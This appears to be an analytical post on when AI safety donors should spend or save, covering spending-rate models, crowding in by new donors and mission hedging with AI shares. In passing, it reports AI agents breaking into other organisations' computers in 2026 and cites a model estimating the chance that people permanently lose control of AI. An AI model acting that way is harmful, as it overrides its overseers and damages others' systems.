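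If the pool for AI safety is $100 billion, as Stein-Perlman estimates, and every donor followed the 5% figure, they would provide about $1.5 billion a year until the end of 2029, on top of the $1.85 billion that private donors expect to give in 2026. If they all followed Carol N's range instead, they would provide $9–15 billion a year, and the field might struggle to spend that well with so few grantmakers.

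A fixed date is also a poor guide to when to spend. If Kokotajlo is right, the intelligence explosion will probably begin before 2029, and MacAskill's own argument would then imply that donors should spend quickly.

Carol N's main argument is the example of giving $1 billion now or $10 billion later. The earlier calculation left out the possibility that AI makes safety work cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys five times as much work by then, and the donor's shares have grown tenfold. Each saved dollar then buys 50 times as much work as it would today. But all the other donors have gained in the same way, so if newcomers multiply funding by N, the total amount of work grows by 50 × N. Compared with spending now, holding does

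50 / (50 × N)^e = 50^(1−e) / N^e

times as much good. The table shows the result when all the newcomers' money goes to AI safety, as in Carol N's example (N = 50), and when only a tenth of it does (N = 5).

| Exponent e | All the new money goes to safety | A tenth of it goes to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

Carol N's conclusion depends mostly on setting e at 1. At that value, cheap AI labour helps a donor who waits no more than a rise in share prices would, because everyone else benefits equally. If AI removes the hiring bottleneck and e falls to 0.3, waiting is better even if all the new money goes to safety. MacAskill and Davidson's case therefore depends more on their claim about hiring than on their claim about returns.

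The amount of new money matters too, and much of it may go to causes other than AI safety. A speaker in Asterisk's conversation noted that $40 billion a year, a common estimate of the new giving, is roughly what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025. If many new donors chose to replace that aid, much less would be left for AI safety.

Carol N also objects to giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which the post compares to letting AI take over. MacAskill had suggested that a donor could let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. People who know how to build an AI system they can trust with that much money have already solved a large part of the alignment problem, and without that knowledge it would be dangerous to rely on the system. The plan works best when AI can do most of the research but people can still check the important parts. Carol N would rather expand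 the use of AI for good now, while people have some control over it.

Other writers argue for spending early on politics and new organisations. *we need unhobbled donors*, written before the November 2026 elections, argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not, partly because the events of 2026 would shape what candidates campaign on in 2028. *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* withdraws its author's earlier suggestion to save money and donate it later. It recommends working for or founding a new charity over taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

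### Lost, won or still undecided

Mowshowitz thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He finds MacAskill's position very hard to understand, because he thinks that by the time the gains arrive, people will either have already lost or be winning and have plenty of money. He accepts that donors may hedge across different futures and save for their own use. But he calls investing in AI in order to give more later "a really bad bet", and thinks that if it had any effect, it would speed up the problem.

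Mowshowitz's argument leaves out a case in which the outcome is still undecided and money is still scarce. Suppose a late dollar is as useful as an early one in that case and useless in every other. Waiting is then better only if the donor's money grows more than tenfold when the case has a 10% chance, or more than about 3.3 times when it has a 30% chance. Mowshowitz must think the chance is very small, but someone who expects a slow and confused intelligence explosion might put it much higher.

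Some important projects may go unfunded even when there is plenty of money overall. Companies might spend billions making their own models reliable while nobody pays to test a treaty inspection method. But a donor who saves money for such gaps has to find one that can still be filled in the time left.

The commenter Denkenberger noticed that MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the July conversation. Carol N suggested this was because MacAskill thinks possible futures vary enormously in how good they are, even if humanity survives. Aiming for one of the best could then be much more valuable than preventing a catastrophe.

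Let s be the chance that humanity survives and f be how good the future is on average if it does, as a share of the best possible future. The expected value of the future is s × f. Suppose s is 0.8 and f is 0.1. Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising f by one percentage point adds 0.008, eight times as much. If f is already 0.7, the two improvements are worth about the same (0.007 and 0.008). This calculation leaves out the cost of each improvement.

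Someone who believes f is low has more reason to save. Much of the work of shaping a good future might come during or after the intelligence explosion, when donors can see which decisions matter. But money for preventing a catastrophe has to arrive before it happens, and saved money is useful only if people survive, so the donor should still want somebody to pay for safety work now.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as safety money. Work to prevent a small group from permanently seizing power counts, because that would clearly be a very bad outcome. A future that is pleasant but could have been far better is harder to call a risk. A large part of MacAskill's case for waiting may concern futures like that, so donors who mainly want to prevent disasters should give his case less weight.

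Even donors who want to improve f may have to start early. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Tillman argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models could end up governing much more capable ones. He says training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations could make that behaviour hard to change. He wants companies to make later changes easier and to watch for precedents they might set without noticing. If he is right, companies are already making some of the choices that determine how good the future is, in documents they treat as provisional.

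## What do models of spending over time say about keeping money back?

Models of spending over time mostly favour giving faster than AI safety donors have, while keeping most of the money invested for now. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, estimate that the best rate is 5–35% of capital a year, while funders at the time were spending at most 3%. Their model is only indirectly relevant to the objection to holding AI shares, because it has a single funder who may learn privately that AGI is close, whereas the objection depends on everyone learning this at about the same time.

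### How the 2022 model works

The funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year they can buy research, buy influence over the people who build AI, or invest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence ranges from personal contacts at AI companies to laws. The funder's money changes each year by

r × Money − x − y

where r is the investment return, x is spending on research and y is spending on influence. With Cook and Corlouer's guesses filled in, the stock of research changes each year by

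x^0.3 − 0.03 × Research

and the stock of influence by

c × y^0.2 × Influence^0.3 − 0.25 × Influence

The powers on x and y produce diminishing returns, the same as exponents e of 0.7 and 0.8 in the earlier formula. The subtracted terms represent decay. Research slowly goes out of date, while half of any influence disappears in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows well may fall behind others. Influence^0.3 reflects reputation, which makes further influence cheaper to get. The full research equation has a similar term, but Cook and Corlouer switched it off. A larger stock of research might let more people work in parallel, or it might give newcomers more to learn, and they could not tell which effect was stronger.

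The factor c is the amount of influence a given sum buys, relative to 2015, when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants. It falls as rivals enter, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, at which point the same sum buys a fiftieth as much influence as in 2015.

This is the main way crowding in enters the model. Suppose a fund grows tenfold before the funder spends it all on influence in one year. If c stays the same and we ignore the reputation effect, the fund buys 10^0.2, or 1.6, times as much influence as the original sum would have bought. A fall in c from 0.6 to 0.38 cancels that gain. But influence also decays, which favours buying it late. After five years, only 29% of the influence bought at the start would remain, so waiting would be better unless c fell below about 0.11.

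Research and influence combine into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness:

Preparedness = (0.6 × Research^0.3 + 0.4 × Influence^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The 0.6 gives research somewhat more weight. The 0.3 controls how well one can replace the other. If it were 1, a funder could succeed with research alone. If it were a large negative number, whichever of the two was scarcer would set the limit. The chance that AGI goes well is then

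Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (Preparedness − P)))

where exp(z) is 2.718 raised to the power z, P is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l sets how steeply the chance rises. On a graph this makes an S shape. More preparedness helps little when failure or success is almost certain, and most when the chance is near 50%.

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−d × t) dt

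Here p(t) is how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and d is a discount of 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. U is the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with later dates counting slightly less. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, and the chance of success is 20% if it arrives in 2030 and 40% if it arrives in 2040. Before discounting, U is 30%. Spending early raises the chance of success for 2030, while investing raises it for 2040.

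The model has around 40 inputs. Cook chose them and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that. A computer then searches for the best spending schedule, but may not find it.

### The recommended rates

The first figure in each cell is the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much higher U is than if the funder spent 4% a year forever.

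| Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The sooner AGI arrives, the faster the funder should spend, at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty speeds up spending if AGI is close and slows it down if AGI is far away, probably because of the curve's S shape. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat left side of the curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. They have time to invest until they can fund enough work to reach the steep part if AGI is decades away, but not if it is eight years away.

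Cook and Corlouer assumed that donors' money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing later to 8.5%, so even a funder who spends 12% a year still ends the first year with more than they started with. In most cases, the best spending schedule raised U by just 5–15% compared with spending only the returns.

Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, to find a spending rate that did well across many scenarios. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than the 35% in the table, though they come from few random samples.

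### Old inputs and new fortunes

Cook and Corlouer's inputs date from October 2022. They counted $32.3 billion of wealth among donors in effective altruism and assumed that about $4 billion of it was for AI safety. The total included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

Losing Bankman-Fried's fortune reduces the growth rate of donors' wealth as well as the starting sum. Cook and Corlouer estimated that this wealth had grown by 21% a year since 2015. Without his money, it grew from $10 billion in 2015 to only $15.3 billion in 2022, or about 6% a year. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, slower growth and a smaller starting sum both lowered the best spending rate.

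The AI boom has since created much larger fortunes. Private donors expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is 2–5% of the $40–100 billion that people close to the field think is available. That is close to the rate Cook and Corlouer criticised. Someone who now expects AGI around the end of 2034 is as many years from it as someone in 2022 who expected it in 2030. If donors spent the $40–100 billion at the 2030 column's rates of 25–35%, they would spend $10–35 billion a year.

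But most of that wealth was still locked up in December 2026, and the model has no limit on how fast spending can rise. In the model, a jump from $2 billion to $35 billion in one year brings diminishing returns, but no difficulty hiring or finding people to assess proposals. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders lack the capacity to vet projects. They suggest making returns depend on how quickly spending has grown, which would favour a gradual rise that starts soon.

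They also ran the model with different amounts of starting money. The last column of this table shows each rise in U divided by the extra money that produced it.

| Starting money | U | Gain per extra $1 billion, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 9% | |
| $2 billion | 22% | 7.9 points |
| $4 billion | 32% | 4.9 points |
| $6 billion | 39% | 3.5 points |
| $40 billion | 67% | 0.8 points |

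In Cook and Corlouer's model, increasing funding from $4 billion to $40 billion doubles the chance of success. Each extra billion between $6 billion and $40 billion adds only a sixth as much as each extra billion between $2 billion and $4 billion. This supports premise 3, that new money lowers the value of each additional dollar, but the result follows largely from their guesses about diminishing returns.

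### The fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer also model a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. Their main results leave the alarm out. When they include it, they assume that one AI company has built AGI and is holding it back as unsafe, while a less careful company is about six months behind. The funder spends part of the remaining money at a steady rate over those months. The funder can't spend all of it, because investments take time to sell, payments take time to arrange, and the funder may doubt that the alarm is real.

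If the funder could spend 10% of their money over six months, U was 36% higher than with no alarm, which would raise a 30% chance of success to about 41%. If they could spend 20% over a year, U was 56% higher, which would raise the same 30% chance to about 47%.

The alarm also raised the optimal amount to spend before it sounded, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. They speculated that an alarm works like extra starting money, bringing the funder closer to the steep part of the S-curve, where early spending achieves more.

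Their other settings suggest two further reasons to spend before the alarm. First, saved money would achieve little afterwards. They expected panic, secrecy and overstretched experts in that period, so they set the exponent on research spending to 0.05, which means ten times as much money buys only 12% more research. The funder can also spend only a tenth or a fifth of its savings then. Second, having twice as much research beforehand makes research after the alarm 23% more productive.

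The version with random inputs supports this explanation. In that version, money was as productive after the alarm as before it, and Cook expected that removing the alarm would raise the best early spending rate. So an alarm can favour either spending or saving, depending on how much money can achieve after it.

Knowing when AGI will arrive is valuable even without an alarm. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares forecasts with median dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was almost sure of the later forecast, then became convinced of the earlier one and changed their spending to match, raised U by about 40%. The opposite correction raised it by about 20%. Changing plans after a small update, such as from 40% to 60% confidence in one forecast, gained almost nothing. These results support responding to strong evidence about dates, but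 they give little reason to delay giving in the hope of a slightly better forecast.

A real alarm would probably be much less clear than the one in the model. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers and companies had paused training, Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed widely about when an intelligence explosion would begin. A donor who keeps money back for the alarm may hear several false ones, or recognise the real one only after most of the six months have passed.

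### Trammell's criticisms

Trammell wrote several pages of comments on the model after what he called a quick skim. He thought the approach was largely right for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget, as long as AI developers and others did not react to the funder's choices. A donor with only part of the budget has to consider how everyone else will respond, as in his own game-theoretic model of patient and impatient donors. He did not know which approach fitted AI safety better.

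Cook replied that the project had begun with preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a narrower field with essentially one large funder. He still thought that treating AI safety donors as one funder worked well enough, because they shared a goal and their work probably did not change AI companies' behaviour much. That assumption was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now, because the donors who may soon provide most of the money are separate people with different priorities, and OpenAI has invited outside safety groups to work inside the company.

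Trammell's other main criticism concerned an error that made the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depend on the unit in which the model counted money. For research, the model raised spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If $1 billion is counted in millions, the sum is 1,000, which gives 7.9 before the alarm and 1.4 after it, so spending after the alarm looks much worse. If the same $1 billion is counted in billions, the sum is 1, which gives 1 in both cases. If it is counted in trillions, the sum is 0.001, and spending after the alarm looks more than five times as good.

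He concluded that the mistakes were large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable, but encouraged others to start from the model and check the details. Cook answered that the main results included no spending after an alarm, and that the model counted money in millions and started with thousands of them, so a lower power did reduce the value of late money, as he had intended. His reply supports the table of spending rates but not the 36% and 56% gains from the alarm, because the size of the reduction still depends on counting in millions.

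### How good would late money have to be?

Cook proposed correcting this in a future version by keeping the same power before and after the alarm and multiplying the amount of research bought after it by a number k. If k is 2, a given sum spent at a given speed buys twice as much research after the alarm as before it. This k, like the one in the earlier formula, represents the quality of the available opportunities.

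This makes it possible to work out when saving is better. Suppose a funder with X dollars can either spend them all on research this year, or let them grow tenfold and spend them in a single year after the alarm. Spending now buys X^0.3 units of research. Waiting buys

k × (10X)^0.3 = 2k × X^0.3

units, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Waiting is therefore better if k is more than about one half. Even a tenfold gain only doubles the research, because the funder has to push it all through in one burst.

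The calculation depends on how long the alarm lasts and on how the funder would otherwise have spent the money. The table gives the k at which the two choices are equal.

| If the funder does not wait | Alarm lasts a year | Alarm lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| Spends everything this year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Spends a fifth each year for five years | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, since few funders would spend everything in one year. Spreading X over five years buys about three times as much research as spending it all at once. The table leaves out the slow decay of research and any returns on unspent money. If investments grew tenfold in five years, those returns would matter more than the decay, and k in the second row would have to be even higher.

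The funder may also be unable to spend all the money in time. If they can spend only a tenth of a fund that has grown tenfold, they spend the original X. In the simplest case, with a one-year alarm and the alternative of spending everything now, k must then be more than 1.

Cook and Corlouer suggested that k might be high because, after the alarm, people would know what AGI looked like, some would work harder, and funders could take risks that would have damaged their reputation before. It might be low because the most useful research might have to take place in secure buildings at one or two companies, and money might no longer motivate people who thought AGI was close. MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving in Forethought's conversation amounts to arguing for a very high k, because donors could buy AI labour. Cook and Corlouer's model does not include labour, but they suggest using a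 productive alarm period to represent a time before AGI when capable AI tools are available.

Cook himself leans the other way, guessing in a later forum comment that money would most likely not be useful after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, and that donors should give more aggressively. Spending could still be productive for a short period just beforehand, but a donor who misses that period may have nothing useful left to buy.

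### If everyone hears the alarm

In the model, the alarm changes only the funder's behaviour. Governments don't announce programmes, companies don't move staff into safety, and no new donors appear. Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of outside research. In their view, outside research can be left out of the model if there is very little of it, but the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal.

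A public alarm could change how large the multiplier k must be for holding to do more good than spending now. Suppose a small donor's shares rise tenfold along with everyone else's, while newcomers multiply total spending by a further factor N. With the research exponent e of 0.7, holding does 2k / N^0.7 times as much good as spending now. For holding to do more good, k must again be more than one half if there are no newcomers, and more than about 1.5 if they multiply spending by 5. If they multiply it by 50, as in Carol N's example, late money must be nearly eight times as productive as money spent now.

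The S shape could weaken this result. The value of one more unit of preparedness is l × Q × (1 − Q), so it depends on Q, the chance of success that other people's work has already produced. If outsiders raise that chance from 10% to 50%, the donor's next unit is worth 2.8 times as much as before. At 90% it is worth the same as at 10%, and at 98% about a fifth as much. A large public effort could therefore make a donor's contribution more valuable for a while, by raising a low chance of success to close to even.

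However, the donor also pays more for each unit when outsiders compete for the same researchers. If e is 0.7, a fortyfold rise in spending makes a dollar buy about a thirteenth as much. Starting from a 10% chance, even the largest possible gain from the S shape would offset only a small part of that loss.

Cook and Corlouer experimented with a steady flow of new funders and doubted that it would change their recommendations much, but they do not say how much money the newcomers brought. They also pooled that money with the existing funds under one planner, who would never pay for a project that a newcomer was about to fund anyway, while separate donors could easily do so.

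The equations also leave out the argument in *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* that safety effort rises and falls with the accidents people can see. If that argument is right, some of the research the funder buys only replaces work that visible accidents would have prompted, but in the equations all of it adds to preparedness.

### Later models

Dickens (2026) uses a much simpler rule in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He wanted to give away his own fund in equal amounts each year until AI made the money irrelevant. He chose this because early gifts can lead to further gains, while later ones benefit from better information, and he did not know which mattered more.

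The date of transformative AI is uncertain, so he divides the fund between possible dates. If he thought five and ten years were equally likely, he would spread half the fund evenly over five years and the other half over ten, giving 15% of the starting fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, he would give around 20% of the fund in the first year and less later. He recommends repeating the calculation before each gift, since every year without transformative AI changes the forecast.

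Dickens leaves out investment returns because he normally expects about 5% a year after inflation. A commenter thought 50–100% was reasonable for funds that specialise in AI. Dickens replied that a fund's recent success is weak evidence that it will continue, because other investors can see the same record. A donor who gives away 20% of a fund each year and earns 5% on the rest has 84% of the original fund after one year. With a 50% return, the donor would have 120%, so later gifts would grow instead of shrinking.

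Another commenter said his own donations depended heavily on the expectation that others would give more as they became richer and more aware of AI. Dickens's rule has no term for growth in other people's giving. Adding one would shift donations earlier, unless later donations became productive enough to offset the effect.

Another forum model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, treats all donors as one, as Cook and Corlouer's model does. But it also assigns money left over after AGI a value equal to the logarithm of the amount. That assumption rewards saving even if the money never makes AI safer, so it does not suit a donor whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

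*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of safety work inside an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the main scenario, which uses judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control during those months. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the period cuts this to 51%.

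In Gan's model, unlike Cook and Corlouer's, danger builds up throughout the period, so safety knowledge protects people from the moment they have it. Suppose the danger were the same in each of the 18 months. A method that halved it from the first month would remove half of the total danger. A method that arrived after nine months would have to remove all the remaining danger to do as well. If most of the danger came in the last few months, waiting would do less harm. Gan finds that early safety work is better in the main scenario unless safety research becomes more productive quickly, which again depends on k.

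The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), gives another reason to wait, which is that knowledge acquired later has less time to go out of date. But it also shows how growing resources can be a reason to do safety work early. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a company that does safety work first and delays its capability research by a year can then follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. A donor with fast-growing assets could apply the same logic by paying now for training and basic research, which take years, and leaving quick projects until the donor is richer.

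## Does this turn mission hedging upside down?

Crowding in could reverse the charitable case for holding AI shares. Mission hedging works only if a dollar does more good when AI progress is fast than when it is slow. If fast progress brings in a lot of other people's money, a dollar may do less good then, but nobody has measured whether it does. Some donors also hold AI shares because they think investors underestimate AI. Crowding in makes that bet less useful, but it can still be worth making.

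The break-even rule helps a donor choose between spending now and spending later. A donor who keeps some money back must also choose which assets to hold. That choice depends on how the value of a dollar differs between possible futures at the same date.

### The covariance test

Let R be the factor by which an asset grows and V the good that each dollar does when the donor spends it. The average good done by a dollar held in the asset is

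E[R × V] = E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V)

where E means the average over possible futures. The covariance, Cov(R, V), is positive if R and V tend to be high in the same futures and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If an AI-linked asset and a broad fund have the same average return, only the covariance separates them. The AI asset is better if its covariance with V is higher than the fund's.

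Suppose there is a 20% chance of fast AI progress. The AI asset grows to 5 times its value if progress is fast and shrinks to 0.625 times if it is slow. The broad fund grows to 1.5 times its value either way, which is also the AI asset's average return. A dollar does 1 unit of good in the slow world, and the table shows the results for different amounts of good per dollar in the fast world.

| Good done by a dollar in the fast world | AI asset, average good | Broad fund, average good |
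|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

In the first row, the AI asset produces 0.2 × 5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 = 3.5 units of good. If crowding in cuts the good a dollar does in the fast world from 3 to 0.5, the asset produces only 1.0 unit, and the fund is better. The ranking flips at the point where a dollar does equal good in both worlds.

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) derives this test for a foundation that moves a little money from one asset to another. The test favours tobacco shares only if a dollar spent against smoking does more good when people smoke more. That condition is plausible, because an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. But the model has only one foundation, so it leaves out the possibility that other funders will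 give more when smoking rises.

Commenters on Hillebrandt's 2018 post noticed this gap. One asked what happens if a problem attracts more funding as it gets worse, as climate change might. They suggested looking for assets that rise when the problem worsens but funding does not improve. Another pointed out that when a harmful industry grows, the problem gets bigger but may also become less neglected or harder to solve, so a dollar could do less good overall.

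*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues that to do the most good on average, a donor needs money when it is most useful, which may not be when the world is in most trouble. In the row with a fast-world value of 0.5, a dollar does more good in the slow world, even though the fast world may be far more dangerous. The broad fund does more good on average in that row, but in the fast world it does only 0.75 units, compared with 2.5 for the AI asset. A donor who cares most about the worst outcomes might choose the AI asset despite its lower average.

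### How good would the opportunities have to be?

In the earlier formula, the value of a dollar depends on the quality of the available opportunities, k, and on total safety spending, S. A dollar does more good in the fast world only if

k_fast / k_slow > (S_fast / S_slow)^e

Fast progress could raise k by making the danger more urgent, or lower it by leaving too little time. The table shows how many times better the fast world's opportunities must be to offset the extra spending there.

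| Spending in the fast world, relative to the slow one | e = 1 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 times | 20 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

The choice between AI shares and a broad fund depends only on how the value of a dollar for safety differs between fast and slow progress. If newcomers will multiply safety spending by ten in both cases, a dollar loses value in both and the ranking of the assets stays the same. That would be a reason to spend sooner, but not to sell AI shares and buy a broad fund. Anthropic's donors only partly fit this case, because they have already made their pledges but will have much more to give if AI does well.

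The difference also depends on what other donors own. Suppose they all hold the AI asset from the example and spend a fixed share of it each year. Their budgets will be eight times as large in the fast world as in the slow one (5/0.625). With an exponent of 1, the AI asset then beats the fund only if opportunities are more than eight times as good in the fast world as in the slow one. If the other donors keep half their money in the broad fund, their budgets will be about three times as large in the fast world, enough to cancel a threefold advantage in opportunities.

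The example also assumes that AI shares rise whenever progress is fast. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that donations are probably most needed if AGI goes badly, which is also when AI shares would probably crash. The post also gives the main counterargument, that a crash would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected.

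Suppose the fast world has two equally likely cases. In one, the AI asset grows to 9.6 times its value, other donors are rich, and a dollar does 0.5 units of good. In the other, governments restrict AI, the asset falls to 0.4 times its value, other donors are poor, and a dollar does 3 units. The asset's average return is still 1.5, and a dollar in the fast world does 1.75 units of good on average, more than in the slow world. But a dollar invested in the AI asset now does only 1.1 units of good on average, compared with 1.7 for the broad fund, because the asset grows most in the case where extra money does the least good.

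### Dickens's model

Dickens's 2022 post tries to apply mission hedging to AI in detail. He imagined a donor who sells a little of an existing holding, such as shares in one technology company, and can invest the money in either AI companies or a diversified portfolio. The donor could use leverage (borrowed money) with either option to bring both to the same volatility.

He assumed that the value of money rises in proportion to AI progress, because faster progress leaves less time for others to find the same safety ideas.

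Dickens used three proxies to estimate the volatility of AI progress. The estimates were 18–20% a year based on the revenue of American industries from 1973 to 2013, 15% based on scores on AI tests from 1985 to 2019, and 4–9% based on forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

Dickens also needed the correlation between AI progress and the shares. A correlation of 1 would mean they moved in perfect step, and 0 would mean they had no relation. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for large American companies in general. He concluded that a simple basket of AI shares would reach 0.3 at best, and thought a carefully chosen one probably could not get above 0.5.

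With these inputs, AI shares usually did worse than the diversified portfolio. To beat a leveraged mix of the world's shares and bonds, they needed a correlation with AI progress of at least 0.25 if the volatility of that progress was 20%, and at least 0.5 if it was 10%. At lower volatility, no plausible correlation was enough. AI shares never beat a portfolio of shares chosen for traits associated with high past returns, which Dickens expected to earn more. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedging.

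A rough calculation shows why the benefit is small. The covariance, expressed as a yearly return, is the correlation multiplied by the volatility of a dollar's value and the volatility of the shares. With a correlation of 0.3 and volatilities of 13% for the dollar's value (near the middle of Dickens's estimates) and 25% for AI shares, this comes to about 1% a year, which a modest difference in expected returns could outweigh.

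His earlier framework, *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, gives a formula for how much to hold. The best share of a portfolio to put into the hedge is

correlation × volatility of the problem / (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

Risk aversion here describes how quickly extra money becomes less useful as the donor gets richer. The hedge combines AI shares with an equal bet against the wider market, leaving only the part of the return that is specific to AI. With a correlation of 0.3, volatilities of 13% and 20%, and a risk aversion of 2, the hedge should make up about 10% of the portfolio. The post also shows that, under a different assumption about how the problem affects the usefulness of money, the donor should bet against the hedge, and should bet more the more closely the hedge is linked to the problem.

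Dickens called the link between progress and the value of money a weak point and said he had basically made it up. He also tried a version in which money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. In that version, mission hedging lost under every plausible set of inputs.

His share-price data end in 2021, before investors could buy shares in a large company that worked almost entirely on AI. Anthropic's value may follow AI progress more closely than a semiconductor index did, but its shares began trading publicly in November 2026, too recently to measure the correlation.

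### The estimate of 2% a year

A commenter in another forum thread reached a more favourable result with a quick spreadsheet. The commenter assumed that AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years if transformative AI came soon and less than the world market if it did not, so that on average they would do no better than the market. The commenter also assumed that money would be 10 times as useful if AI came soon, and that each doubling of a donor's wealth would add the same amount of good. Under these assumptions, holding AI shares was as valuable as earning an extra 2% a year.

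Another commenter objected that AI shares are more volatile, which reduces long-run growth. For example, an investment that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up a quarter below where it started. When the commenter allowed for this, the 2% benefit became a loss of 1.1% a year. But when the commenter assumed that money would be 100 times as useful if AI came soon, instead of 10 times, the loss became a gain of 24% a year.

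The answer depends mostly on a number that neither commenter tried to measure. The assumption that money will be 10 times as useful is also stronger than it may seem, because it has to hold after other people have added their money. If safety spending is 20 times as high when AI comes soon, and e is 0.7, the opportunities must be about 81 times as good for a dollar to do 10 times as much.

Dickens similarly assumed in his main model that a dollar always becomes more useful as AI advances. Neither his model nor the spreadsheet includes funders who give more as AI advances. Such crowding in could make the link between AI progress and the usefulness of a dollar weaker or even negative. That would strengthen Dickens's conclusion, because he found that hedging usually lost even under an assumption that favours it. In the spreadsheet, however, holding AI shares helps only because money is more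 useful when AI comes soon. If money is less useful then, holding them does more harm than good.

### The case for AI shares as a hedge

Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor and an early investor in Anthropic, has defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He said in a forum discussion that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster.

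The last of these is the claim mission hedging requires, but only if "more needed" means that each dollar does more good. A faster race to build AI could increase the need for safety work and also bring in so much money that one more dollar does little.

Tallinn's claim is most plausible when AI progress is faster than expected but few other funders have reacted. Early investors may already be richer, while safety groups are still short of money. The claim is also plausible for groups that refuse money from AI companies and their staff, since the new fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI would not help them.

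However, a donor can use the gains only if they can sell the shares in time. Tallinn said the difficulty of selling stakes in private companies was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy doesn't work too well if AI comes very soon. In the two-world example, suppose the AI asset grows fivefold in the fast world but the donor can sell only a fifth of it while the money is still useful. Even if a dollar does 3 units of good in that world, the asset's average falls from 3.5 to 1.1, well below the fund's 2.1.

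The covariance test also leaves out any harm from the investment itself. Critics have told Tallinn that people who worry about AI should not fund it, and he accepts that the criticism is fair. The risk is probably much smaller for someone who buys listed shares from another investor. In one model that Roth Tran reviews, a polluting company cleans up only if green investors make up at least 20% of its investors. Hillebrandt points out that money for a start-up is more likely to make a difference, because the company might not have found it elsewhere.

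### Hedging is not the same as betting against the market

A commenter on Dickens's post pointed out that people often confuse two reasons for owning AI shares. One is that money matters more when AI progress is fast. The other is that investors underestimate AI, so the shares are underpriced. Dickens replied that he had dealt only with the first reason, hedging.

The two reasons correspond to the two terms in the covariance formula. A hedge raises Cov(R, V), while a successful bet raises E[R], the average return. Crowding in can make the covariance negative, but the shares could still be mispriced.

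Suppose share prices reflect the 20% chance of fast progress in the example, but a well-informed donor thinks the true chance is 40%. By the donor's estimate, the AI asset has an average return of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the fund. Even if crowding in cuts the value of a dollar in the fast world to 0.5, the AI asset does 1.4 units of good on average and the fund does 1.2. The donor should therefore hold the AI asset as a bet that the market underestimates the chance of fast progress, even though it is a bad hedge.

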